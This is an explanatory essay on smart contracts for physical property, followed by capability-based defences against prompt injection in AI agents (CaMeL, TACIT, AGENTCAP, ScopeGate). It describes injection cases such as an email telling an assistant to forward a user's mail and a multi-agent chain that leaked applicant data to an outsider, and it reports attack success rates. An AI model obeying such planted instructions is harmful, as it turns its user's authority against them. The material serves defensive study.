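When the dollar issuer's machine completes a deposit, Bob has the money, because having it just means being credited with it in the issuer's records. Tractors and houses, however, exist outside the records. A program can change a tractor's registered owner in milliseconds, but the tractor stays in the seller's barn until somebody hands it over. Similarly, when a house's registered owner changes, the family living there stays until they leave or somebody evicts them.

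In *The digital path* (2003), Miller and Stiegler proposed a way to close this gap for people in poor countries, whose property often has no official record.

### Houses that cannot secure a loan

They started from the work of the economist Hernando de Soto, whose researchers estimated that people in poor countries had $9.3 trillion worth of buildings without formal title, more than half the value of all publicly traded American companies. A family's neighbours may respect its claim to a house so firmly that nobody would try to evict the family. A distant bank still won't lend against the house, because it has no reason to think the neighbours would let it take possession if the family defaulted.

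Governments had tried to fix this by sending surveyors and setting up registries. Most of these efforts failed because the registries left out each village's existing unwritten rules about who could do what with land. People kept trading in the old way, so the registries soon listed the wrong owners. De Soto's programme in Peru worked the local rules into national law and helped a quarter of a million people formalise their assets in four years, but the work was slow and officials often resisted it.

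Miller and Stiegler wanted to avoid the national government by having a well-known foreign institution, such as Citibank in New York, keep the register of titles. Each village's rules would go into a smart contract, which a contract host can run without understanding the rules. If custom lets a cousin borrow the tractor for one week of every harvest, the contract can include that rule without Citibank needing to know the reason for it.

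### Selling a tractor

In their example, somebody in village A sells a tractor through the New York registry to somebody in village D, a couple of villages away. Suppose the price is $2,000. The two swap title and money through an escrow exchange. The seller now has the $2,000 but also still has the tractor, and the buyer has only a title entry in the New York registry.

Miller and Stiegler admit that the internet can carry information but not force. As a first remedy, they propose that independent raters record how often each village has honoured past transfers and publish the likelihood that it will honour the next one. Title insurance would protect the buyer better, but an insurer would need a great deal of capital to start, while a rater risks only its reputation.

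If village A has honoured 90 of its last 100 transfers, a buyer who goes by the average should pay no more than $1,800 for a $2,000 tractor. Suppose the seller takes the $1,800 and keeps the tractor. The village's record falls to 90 out of 101, and later sellers of similar tractors can each expect about $1,782, which is $18 less than before.

The rating is therefore a commons, like Hardin's pasture, and it will last only if the village can discipline its members. Miller and Stiegler expect villages to do this by traditional means, because a bad rating hurts everyone in the village. That may be realistic, but it leaves the tractor under the kind of local governance that Miller, in his 2013 paper, expected to break down as the number of users grew.

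### Sam on video

A rating gives a community little reason to evict a neighbour. Miller and Stiegler imagine a man named Bob whose late father borrowed against the family home. A stranger calls and tells Bob to leave, citing electronic records that Bob cannot check. Bob's community could evict him, but it has no reason to believe the stranger over Bob.

Miller and Stiegler's answer, borrowed from Nick Szabo, is to film the parties to a contract as they discuss what it means, and to store the video with the title. The lender can then show Bob and his neighbours a recording of Sam explaining which rights he is giving up. They thought this would persuade most communities, "given general confidence the video is not fake". That condition was easier to meet in 2003, before AI systems could produce convincing fake videos. Miller and Stiegler suggested time-stamping recordings, which would expose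 a fake made after the dispute began, but not one made on the day of the loan.

### Split contracts

Code also cannot express much of what people agree to. The buyer in village D wants a tractor "in good working order", and no program can define that. Miller and Stiegler propose a split contract with an automated part, a text in ordinary language, and an agreement on who will interpret the text in a dispute. AMIX had worked this way.

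For the tractor, the code might hold the $2,000 until the buyer confirms delivery. The program also includes moves for declaring a dispute, such as a complaint about the gearbox, and for entering the arbitrator's decision. Most sales would not involve a dispute. Miller and Stiegler accept that the "real" contract is then the text as the arbitrator reads it, and that the code is a cheaper approximation for cases in which nobody objects.

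A contract can also run only partly as code. A mortgage's payment schedule can be code, while the family's rights in the house are recorded in a text or a film, with a named arbitrator. A distant lender must then study those rights before accepting them as security. Miller and Stiegler concede that a seller may lose a sale because a local contract is hard to understand, and that only standardised contracts can trade on large exchanges.

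### The hazards they conceded

They called their plan untested, expected more problems than they could foresee, and warned of "the blind spots of wishful thinking". Their greatest worry was political. A villager who relies on Citibank escapes the local government but depends on the American one, over which the villager has even less influence. They proposed spreading each contract over several hosts in different countries and requiring, say, five of seven to agree on the outcome. This would make the record very hard to corrupt, but the tractor itself would still be in one place and subject to the government there.

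### A document tied to the asset

Later attempts to link records to physical things have mostly relied on a legal document, a company or a machine. The document came first. Ian Grigg and Gary Howland developed it for a bond-trading system because the terms of bonds vary too much to fit in a database. In *The Ricardian Contract*, Grigg asks what somebody has after receiving a digital dollar or a digital gram of gold. An early digital cash system had identified its first real currency only by the number 4.

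A Ricardian contract is a single text file in which an issuer promises something to whoever holds the asset. People can read it and programs can extract terms from it. The issuer signs it digitally, and anyone can then compute its hash, a short number derived from the whole text. Every payment record includes the hash. If the issuer later changes a clause, the new text's hash won't match the one in the holders' records. Holders can therefore detect what Grigg calls "frog-boiling", the gradual rewriting of terms by the stronger party.

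Grigg treated each hash as unique to one document, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash using SHA-1, the hash function he used. A dishonest issuer could use that weakness to prepare two versions of a contract in advance, so the design now needs a newer function.

With gold, the document might promise the holder one gram from a named vault on request. The document is clear evidence of the promise and identifies an issuer the holder can sue. If the vault is empty, the holder has a strong legal claim, but the issuer may have no money to pay it.

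OpenBazaar, an online market that opened in 2016, used Ricardian contracts to sell ordinary goods. The buyer and seller signed a file that described the item, the price and the delivery terms. The buyer could put bitcoin into an escrow account, and releasing it required two of three keys, held by the buyer, the seller and a moderator. If a parcel arrived broken, the moderator read the contract and sided with either the buyer or the seller. This was close to a split contract, but it controlled only the payment, not the parcel. The company that maintained the market ran out of money and withdrew its support in 2021.

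### A company that holds the houses

RealT, a Florida company also known as Real Token, sold tokens for rental homes, mostly in Detroit. It generally assigned each property to a separate company and sold interests in that company, starting at about $50. According to Mogul, a competitor, the tokens generally represented shares or membership interests, not direct title to a building. A token holder therefore depended on the company having a deed that let it rent out the house, and on a tenant paying the rent.

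Sometimes the company selling the tokens did not hold the deed to the property. From July 2023 RealT sold tokens for 39 homes on Detroit's east side, and investors paid more than $2.72 million. Outlier Media's *Crypto real estate company RealT collected millions from investors for Detroit properties* (2025) reported that the deeds still named the previous owner two years later. RealT had agreed to buy the homes from that owner for $1.1 million. RealT said it had already paid 80 percent of the price and that the owner had not supplied the right documents. The owner disputed this.

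An escrow exchange could have prevented this failure by holding the investors' money until the county recorded a deed in the company's name, and refunding it if that didn't happen by a deadline. RealT's offering memo described signing a purchase agreement, selling the tokens and then completing the purchase, but investors got their tokens whether or not the purchase went through.

Escrow would not have repaired the roofs of RealT's properties in Detroit. In July 2025 the city sued RealT, its founders, Remy and Jean-Marc Jacobson, and 165 affiliated companies over conditions at more than 400 properties. City of Detroit's *City scores major win for tenants living in troubled Real Token properties* (2025) reports that a judge barred RealT from collecting rent on any property that lacked a certificate of compliance with the housing code. Tenants could pay into escrow accounts, which RealT could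 use only for repairs, and RealT could not evict tenants who did so. In a statement carried by ClickOnDetroit (2025), RealT said that its outside property managers had stolen the maintenance money. One manager that RealT sued denies wrongdoing.

The order cut off the tokens' income without changing their code. RealT had advertised returns of 6 to 16 percent a year, according to the city's complaint (Roosevelt Institute, 2025). In February 2026 RealT told investors that "the model no longer works" and suspended the weekly payments (Outlier Media, *The model no longer works*, 2026). Nearly all the tokens were selling for far less than their original price. The city had also filed hundreds of notices in the county's land records, warning that anyone who bought one of the houses would also take on its legal liability. No such warning applied to buyers of the tokens, who were also exposed to the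 houses' legal problems.

On 22 April 2026 the judge approved an agreement that put an outsider, Charles Bullock, in charge of about 700 properties. His powers include repairing, selling and demolishing buildings and deciding on evictions (Outlier Media, *Crypto real estate company cedes control of portfolio to third party*, 2026). The escrow account held just under $640,000, about $900 a property. Mogul reports that RealT had raised about $140 million, and that on 2 July Jean-Marc Jacobson told investors it would sell everything and close.

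RealT's investors had little chance of noticing the neglect. Its later offerings excluded US residents, and probably few investors had seen the houses. Investors could trade their tokens at any hour, but this didn't help them appoint a better manager or find out whether the heating worked. Many landlords who don't issue tokens also neglect their houses, and the court has not ruled on all of the city's allegations.

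### A machine that obeys the holder

Szabo's favourite example of a primitive smart contract was the vending machine. It holds both the drink and the coins before releasing either, and returns the coins if the drink gets stuck. It needs no court to enforce the sale because the drink is already inside it. Miller and Stiegler add that customers know the machine acts for the seller, since the seller owns it.

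Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's code, hoped to do the same for flats and bicycles, with locks that would open for whoever had paid on Ethereum. Another firm bought it in 2019, before its locks had sold widely. Farm machinery provided a harder test in 2022, when Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them about 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the machines, they found that somebody had locked them remotely. They reportedly looked for technicians to bypass the lock, and they could still sell the parts.

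The lock helped the dealer more than any court could have in occupied territory. It made the machines much less useful to the thieves but did not get them back. A registry in New York with the same power to lock machines could have made the seller in village A hesitate to keep the buyer's tractor.

Whoever controls such a lock can also misuse it or make mistakes. Szabo's car that stops working when the borrower misses payments now exists, and in 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a loan servicer, USASF, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times. The law forbids some locks. Michigan, like most American states, bars landlords from locking out tenants without a court order, so RealT could not lawfully have used its tokens to control the front doors. Devices work best for things that are small or movable, are hard to use without their electronics,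 and are not homes.

### Who tells the software what happened?

A lock can detect that a door has opened, but someone has to tell the software whether the roof leaks. Blockchain programmers use the term "oracle" for a service that supplies a contract with outside facts. The contract acts on whatever the oracle reports, so a false report has the same effect as a true one.

RealT was the main source of facts about its own houses. It told investors that 24 of the 25 properties it offered in January 2025 were occupied. When Outlier Media checked postal data some months later, 14 of them were vacant. A few tenants may have left by then, but RealT had also claimed a 2 percent vacancy rate across all its properties, while the postal data suggested about 20 percent.

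RealT also kept paying investors for houses that had collected no rent for months or years. Investors could check on the blockchain that the money had arrived, and might reasonably have concluded that a tenant was living there and paying rent. The payment record was accurate, but it couldn't show where the money had come from.

A contract can ask several reporters and take the majority answer. This helps against one liar, but seven reporters who all copy the landlord's spreadsheet are no more reliable than one. A contract can also require each reporter to post a deposit and forfeit it for a false report. The reporter has reason to be honest only if the deposit and future fees are worth more than the bribe, and somebody still has to establish that the report was false. Sending a mechanic to inspect a $2,000 tractor may cost more than the parties are willing to pay.

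Facts that many people already record are much easier to verify. From 2017, the insurer AXA sold flight-delay policies that an Ethereum contract paid automatically when a plane landed at least two hours late. Flight times are public, so nobody had to inspect anything. AXA withdrew the product two years later because too few people bought it.

Courts also need reports, but they can question the people who make them. In September 2026 a Detroit judge ordered a longtime tenant to leave a duplex linked to RealT. Law360's *Detroit Judge Orders RealToken Tenant Out Of Unsafe Home* reports that the judge relied largely on a structural engineer's testimony that the building would cost about $200,000 to rehabilitate. The tenant's side could challenge that estimate before anybody acted on it. A contract that evicted people on an oracle's report would need a similar pause and somebody to hear objections.

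### When the buyer is an AI agent

Suppose Ann asks an AI agent to buy the tractor. The agent can hold a purse, use an escrow exchange and receive the digital title. But the law does not treat an AI system as a person, so the agent cannot own the tractor, sue a seller who keeps it, or answer a lawsuit. Unless legislatures adopt proposals to give AIs legal rights, a person or a company has to do those things.

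Sellers of physical assets already check buyers' identities. According to Mogul, RealT let only approved wallets trade its tokens, and approval required an identity check. An agent could have used Ann's approved wallet but could not have obtained approval in its own name.

Whoever runs an agent may not automatically own what it acquires. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an AI system could not be the inventor named in a patent application, because an inventor must be a person. It also rejected the argument that the system's owner was entitled to patents on its inventions just because he owned it. Patents follow their own rules, and a purchase is simpler, since courts can treat the agent as a tool that Ann used to buy something. But Ann would be safer if the contract named her as the buyer, particularly if the agent runs on another company's computers and also shops for other people.

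Control and title can also separate later. If Ann dies, the agent's references still work, and it may keep renting out a tractor that now belongs to her heirs. If the agent acts for no person or company, there is no owner to complain when a thief takes the tractor, and anyone the tractor injures has nobody to sue.

A company could hold the title instead. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might let software run a company that has no human members. But many states dissolve a company that remains without members, often after 90 days. RealT's affiliates show why courts look for people behind companies. Detroit asked the court to hold the Jacobsons personally liable for repairs, and the April agreement requires them to contribute more money if the escrow account runs out.

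Ann can keep the title in her own name and give the agent a caretaker, which lets it rent out the tractor but not sell it. She can switch the caretaker off if the agent starts accepting bad customers. If the tractor's brakes fail in the meantime, the injured farmer will sue Ann.

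## How well do capabilities limit what an AI agent can do?

Few of today's AI agents are limited as narrowly as Ann's agent is by its caretaker. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread quickly after its release in November 2025, runs on its user's own computer, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that assistants of this kind have access to the user's files and online services. Such an agent has the same powers whether it is moving money or looking up a train. Miller made the same complaint about Solitaire, but unlike Solitaire, these agents can take instructions from strangers.

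### A deputy that cannot tell who is speaking

An agent's language model receives Ann's request as text, along with the emails, web pages and documents that the agent reads while it works. Models learn to treat some of this text as commands and the rest as material, but they sometimes confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits those mistakes by putting text where the agent will read it, to steer the agent away from its user's instructions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward all its user's mail to a third party. The sender has no access to the mailbox but the assistant does, so an assistant that obeys is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler.

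Agents often pass work to other agents, and each agent in the chain can be tricked into misusing its authority. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) therefore describes agents as reproducing Hardy's confused deputy problem "at scale".

Replacing file names with references was enough to fix the compiler, but an agent is harder to protect. Suppose Ann's agent holds a reference to an object that sends mail to any address. An attacker only has to put an address in a document the agent reads, and the agent can use its own authority to send mail there. Unforgeable references don't help here, but a narrower object that sends mail only to Bob would. Ann's protection therefore depends on how finely somebody has divided up her powers before the agent starts work.

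Better models resist more of these attacks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tested 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models attempted it 19% of the time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no outside protection. The paper warns against reading this as immunity, because a large public competition had found attacks that worked on every frontier model it tested. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison writes that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

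### What the common frameworks check

The software around a model can block an action that the model was fooled into attempting. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, checked whether three widely used toolkits do this by default: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can see, but by default none checks whether the user would allow the particular values in a call.

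LangChain, for example, looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs the tool. This check doesn't catch an attacker's account number, because it also has the right form. Mellafe Zuvic set up a mock shop whose agent could change the account that receives the shop's income. When given a call that redirected the income to an attacker's account, LangChain made the change. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

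In the audit, "capability gating" means choosing which tools are visible, which has little to do with object capabilities. It is more like deciding which programs Ann may start without limiting what those programs then do. The audit covered only public code, so it would not show any further checks made by Stripe's own servers, which may exist. Developers can also add their own checks, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three products.

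His remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and checks each call against rules that the model cannot change, such as a list of approved accounts and a maximum payment. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks. An AI attacker that could read the reason for each refusal then made 40 attempts, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its forbidden calls. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because a simple comparison with the maximum did not catch it. The 20-line mint avoids this mistake by accepting only whole numbers.

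ScopeGate is an access control list that belongs to the operator, and the agent holds no capabilities. Other designs put the limits somewhere else.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models. Suppose Ann asks her agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him that the meeting is at three. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, walk through a plan of this kind:

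1. A privileged model, which sees Ann's request but not the chat, writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with its own label.
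4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An attacker who has written in the chat can make the quarantined model return the wrong address but cannot add a fourth instruction to the program, because the model that wrote the program never sees the chat. The policy function then determines whether the message goes to that address.

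DeepMind calls the labels "capabilities", but they are not object capabilities in E's sense, because a label doesn't give anyone the ability to do anything. The interpreter can call every tool, and a central policy uses the labels to determine when it should.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a standard test in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions.

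Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. They asked a system of three agents to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent pasted the summary into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

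Their repair splits each request into an instruction and a set of sealed values, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers set no policies on the data in these tests, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

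Writing the plan first can also lower an agent's success rate. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered it by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened when an agent learned something partway through a task that called for a step it had not planned. A person would change the plan at that point, but CaMeL fixes the plan in advance so that an attacker can't make the agent change it.

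### References inside the agent's code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to E. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala. A program can reach files, other programs and the network only through references it holds. Before a program runs, the compiler also works out which references each piece of code could use, and rejects the program if it breaks the rules.

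This lets TACIT enforce a rule that E cannot. In E, a program that holds both a secret and a reference to the network can send the secret out. TACIT puts secrets in a sealed container, and the agent can work on the contents only with functions that hold no references. The compiler accepts a function that counts the words in a secret contract but rejects one that also writes the contract to a file, because it would need a reference to the file. When the agent prints a result, the user sees the text and the agent sees a row of asterisks. If a job needs a language model to read the contract, the agent can send the contract to a separate, trusted model, and the answer comes back sealed.

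Odersky and colleagues planted ten kinds of attack in a software project that contained secret files, and combined each with 12 ordinary tasks. They added 11 requests in which the user openly or deceptively asked for the secrets. They tested each of two models in 131 trials with the secrets sealed and 131 with them unsealed.

| Model | Trials with no leak, unsealed | Trials with no leak, sealed | Ordinary tasks done, unsealed | Ordinary tasks done, sealed |
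|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 100% | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.6% | 100% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

A working compiler should produce these perfect scores. It is more surprising that the models could still do the work, since they had few examples of this kind of Scala to learn from. On simulated airline and shop service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when writing Scala than when calling tools in the usual way. On repairs to real software, the one model tested scored slightly lower with Scala, at 41.7% against 43.3%.

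TACIT and CaMeL were about equally secure on AgentDojo, but neither consistently completed more tasks. With each of two models, at most one of 963 attacks succeeded against either system. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81% of the office tasks and TACIT completed 53%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed only 1% of the travel tasks and TACIT completed 64%.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. An agent could slowly leak a secret by varying how long its programs take to run. If the agent is allowed to start an outside program, the compiler can't control what that program does. Users also have to trust the compiler, the library of permitted operations and the model that reads the secrets.

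Endo, a project built on Hardened JavaScript, controls access through references alone. It runs code in compartments that start with no access to the outside world, and it connects objects on different machines through a protocol for passing references. Endo demonstrates the two together in a system for confined plug-ins. An agent running as a plug-in can use only the objects someone has given it. It keeps private names for them, which Endo calls pet names, so it can't use a file name from an attacker's document unless it already has a reference under that name.

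Endo and TACIT both use object capabilities in E's sense, although TACIT also lets any part of a program name some references, because its compiler tracks their use. A language model produces text, and some software has to turn a name in that text into a reference. Neither system can stop the model from being fooled. If an attacker persuades the agent to use an object it holds, the object will respond as usual.

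### A permit for every call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent no standing powers. The agent must request permission from a policy engine for each tool call. If the engine approves, it issues a signed token that names the agent, session, action, resource and stated purpose. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

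In the sample policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and is good for one payment. The agent must already hold a token for reading the balance, and the recipient must appear in a source that the policy trusts, such as Ann's own request. If Ann asks the agent to pay her plumber and the agent reads a planted note with instructions to pay somebody else, the engine blocks that payment because the new recipient appears only in untrusted text. Ann's payment to the plumber can still go through.

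An agent can give part of its authority to another agent. For example, a supervising agent with a token to read a folder of invoices might assign part of its job to a worker, which then uses a helper.

| Holder | Action | Resource | Calls allowed | Expires | Further handovers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | read | invoices | 10 | 12:01:00 | 3 |
| Worker | read | invoices | 4 | 12:00:45 | 2 |
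| Helper | read | invoices | 4 | 12:00:20 | 1 |

The action and the resource must stay the same at every step. The number of calls and the expiry time can stay the same or shrink, and the number of further handovers must fall. If the worker asks for 11 calls, or for permission to write, the system treats the request as malformed. When the helper uses its token, the gateway checks every signature back to the policy engine and checks that nobody has revoked any token in the chain. Revoking the supervisor's token therefore stops the worker and the helper too.

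Under this rule, the supervisor cannot narrow the resource, so it cannot give the worker access to just one invoice. In E, the supervisor could do that by writing a small forwarding object. The rule also compares each token only with its parent, so by itself it would let the supervisor give ten calls to each of five workers, or 50 in all. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends instead that all the delegates draw on one shared allowance, which is how the mint's purses already work.

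AGENTCAP's tokens are unforgeable, but they are not property in the sense Miller and colleagues had in mind. Only the agent named in a token can use it, and that agent can pass it on only if the central policy allows its kind of agent to delegate to the recipient's kind. In Smith's terms, this is governance. The tokens do have an advantage over E's references between machines, because a thief who copies a token from a log must also pose as the named agent to use it.

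Macaroons lie between the two. A macaroon is a token that works for whoever holds it, and any holder can restrict it by adding conditions, such as "expires at noon" or "only this folder". Each condition changes the signature irreversibly, so later holders can add conditions but cannot remove any. A holder can pass a macaroon on without involving the issuer, which makes macaroons much more like E's references than AGENTCAP's tokens are. Tallam considers them the closest ancestor of delegation schemes for agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one recent system, CAPMAS, that uses macaroons for agents and decides what each agent's task requires partly by matching meanings. The signature prevents a delegate from widening its permission but does not ensure that the original permission was sensible.

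### How AGENTCAP performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two models on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar test that covers harmful actions and data theft. They ran every task with and without AGENTCAP.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Tasks done under attack, without | Tasks done under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
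| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

On tasks under attack, the protected agents stayed within 4.18 percentage points of their usefulness without protection. With nobody attacking, protection lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate on AgentDojo by 7.2 points, or about 7 of the 97 tasks. Ann would notice this second drop, because nobody will be attacking on most of her working days.

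The zeros are impressive, but each comes from a single run. Zero successes in 949 trials is consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%, even against the same attacks, by the method Peters-Gill and colleagues use. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the policy and look for what it fails to cover. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tests against such attackers to future work.

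They also wrote the policies by hand, using descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They froze the policies before the tests began, so they did not tailor the policies to the results. But they knew which tasks the agents would face, while Ann's agent will be given tasks that nobody described to the policy's author.

### Mistakes in the policy

In all of GPT-4o's remaining failures, the gate enforced its rules, but the rules didn't cover the attack. Some attacks only required the agent to write something in its answer, which a gate in front of the tools doesn't check. In others, the attacker chose an input the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or planted the text in a field the policy hadn't marked as untrusted.

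A policy can also forbid too much. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks policies for contradictions. In a sample customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

Its response to suspicious behaviour could cause similar trouble. Each refusal cuts an agent's trust score by 30%. Under the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, and the sample bank policy requires 0.8 for a payment. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 uneventful calls to recover. Even an attacker who could not steal Ann's money might stop her paying her bills by planting text that provokes a refusal.

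Object capabilities have no central policy to get wrong, but somebody still has to decide which references to hand over. A careless developer can give an Endo agent the whole mailbox as easily as a careless administrator can write a rule that allows it. A reviewer checks AGENTCAP by reading its policy, but checks object capabilities by following references from object to object, which is harder for a whole company and easier for one small agent.

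*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches for agents that write their own tools. An agent needs a capability for every operation, and the operation must also fall within a limit set for the task, fit a budget, and either pass a policy check or get a person's approval. A new tool lets the agent request more operations but gives it no new permissions. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals out of 119 in the system's own tests.

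### Misuse within the limits

Even under a perfect policy, an agent can do harm with the powers it needs. In TACIT's one failure on AgentDojo, the user wanted to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but included the planted praise when it repeated the reviews to the user. Odersky and colleagues blame the way the test counts successes, since nothing forbade the agent to quote public reviews. That seems fair, but an agent that passes on planted advice could lead its user to a bad choice. Rajani and colleagues had found the same limit in ordinary programs.

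CaMeL has a version of this problem too. If the plan includes one step for overdue invoices and another for the rest, an attacker who can alter an invoice can choose which step runs. The interpreter allows either because both are in the plan.

Capabilities also cannot make an agent finish a job. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must open a ticket for every incident, then resolve it or pass it to a specialist before stopping. An agent that opens the ticket and then does nothing has failed at its job without exceeding its permissions. Their extension of CaMeL checks the plan before it runs and rejects one that could end with the ticket still open. This check requires a complete plan in advance, which CaMeL has but an agent that decides each step as it goes does not.

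Even without an attacker, an agent that misunderstands Ann, or has picked up aims she would not share, can do all of these things with the same references. Capabilities limit the damage whatever the cause, which is a good reason to use them even with models that seem trustworthy.

### Requests too vague to become permissions

When Ann chose a file in the text editor, she also gave the editor permission to use it. With an agent, she doesn't make that choice, because the point of having an agent is that she doesn't have to. If she says "sort out my taxes", she has not named a file, a bank account or an accountant, and she may not know which of them the job requires.

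Zhou and Zhang see a basic difficulty with agents in that a user states a goal and the agent finds out what access it needs as it works. Two plans for the same goal can need very different authority. An agent preparing a report could process the records on the user's own machine or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan discloses them to another company. *Access Control for Agentic AI* suggests comparing the plans that would achieve the goal and choosing one that needs little authority before deciding on the exact permissions.

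A person or program still has to turn Ann's sentence into permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes translating it into a policy that a person can review, and lists detecting ambiguous requests as a problem that still needs research. A policy written by a language model can be too strict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AGENTCAP with Progent, a system in which the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed 60% of the tasks under attack, compared with AGENTCAP's 75%. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they permitted only the values that the model had expected.

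An attacker can also exploit a model that writes policies, because any untrusted text the model reads before writing the rules can influence them. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy that depends on a model's output at any stage, including rules drafted long before the agent runs. This is safe, but people then have to write all the rules by hand.

### Asking the user

The agent could start with few powers and ask Ann for more. *Capability Myths Demolished* and Miller's thesis say little about programs that ask repeatedly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that relying on such requests moves the burden to users, who are likely to approve broad increases just to get the work done. Odersky and colleagues also note that people tend to ignore confirmation requests after seeing too many. An agent that starts with narrow powers may end up with more authority, once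 its user tires of the requests, than one given a moderate grant that somebody thought about beforehand.

Asking users fewer and better questions would help. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies the user's standing rules first and asks the user only about what the rules don't settle. Other designs let people answer by consequence, such as always asking before anything leaves the company, so one answer covers many tools. Some try to predict the user's answer, which saves effort but again relies on a model's guess where the user's judgement was supposed to count.

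Another approach is to limit what an approval can do. In Agent libOS, a person's approval cannot substitute for a missing capability or raise the limit set for the task. If Ann has given her agent only a caretaker that rents out the tractor, clicking "yes" to a request to sell it has no effect. She would have to grant that power herself, outside the conversation with the agent. That is less convenient but probably worth the trouble for a sale. For the dozens of small permissions in an afternoon's work, she will probably want to make a larger grant at the start.

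## Do capabilities suit payment and contracts between AI agents?

The larger grant Ann makes at the start of the afternoon will often have to include money. By late 2026, people could let an AI agent pay with a signed mandate, its own card or a blockchain wallet. All three can cap what the agent spends, but they differ in where the money is held and who loses it when the agent buys the wrong thing.

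### Mandates, cards and wallets

A mandate is a digitally signed statement that authorises an agent to spend somebody's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for mandates. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that a mandate caps the signer's losses and leaves a record that the signer cannot later deny. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that agents' permissions still mostly concern price, timing and the kind of product.

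Businesses can also give an agent a payment card. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Mercury, which provides banking services to startups, launched Agent Cards in August 2026. The customer sets a budget and chooses the merchants and spending categories. Any payment outside those rules fails automatically, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive said customers had already been giving agents the company's ordinary virtual cards.

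OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened in November 2026, is stricter and requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman thinks this requirement will not last, because an agent that always has to ask for approval is just "a faster checkout button".

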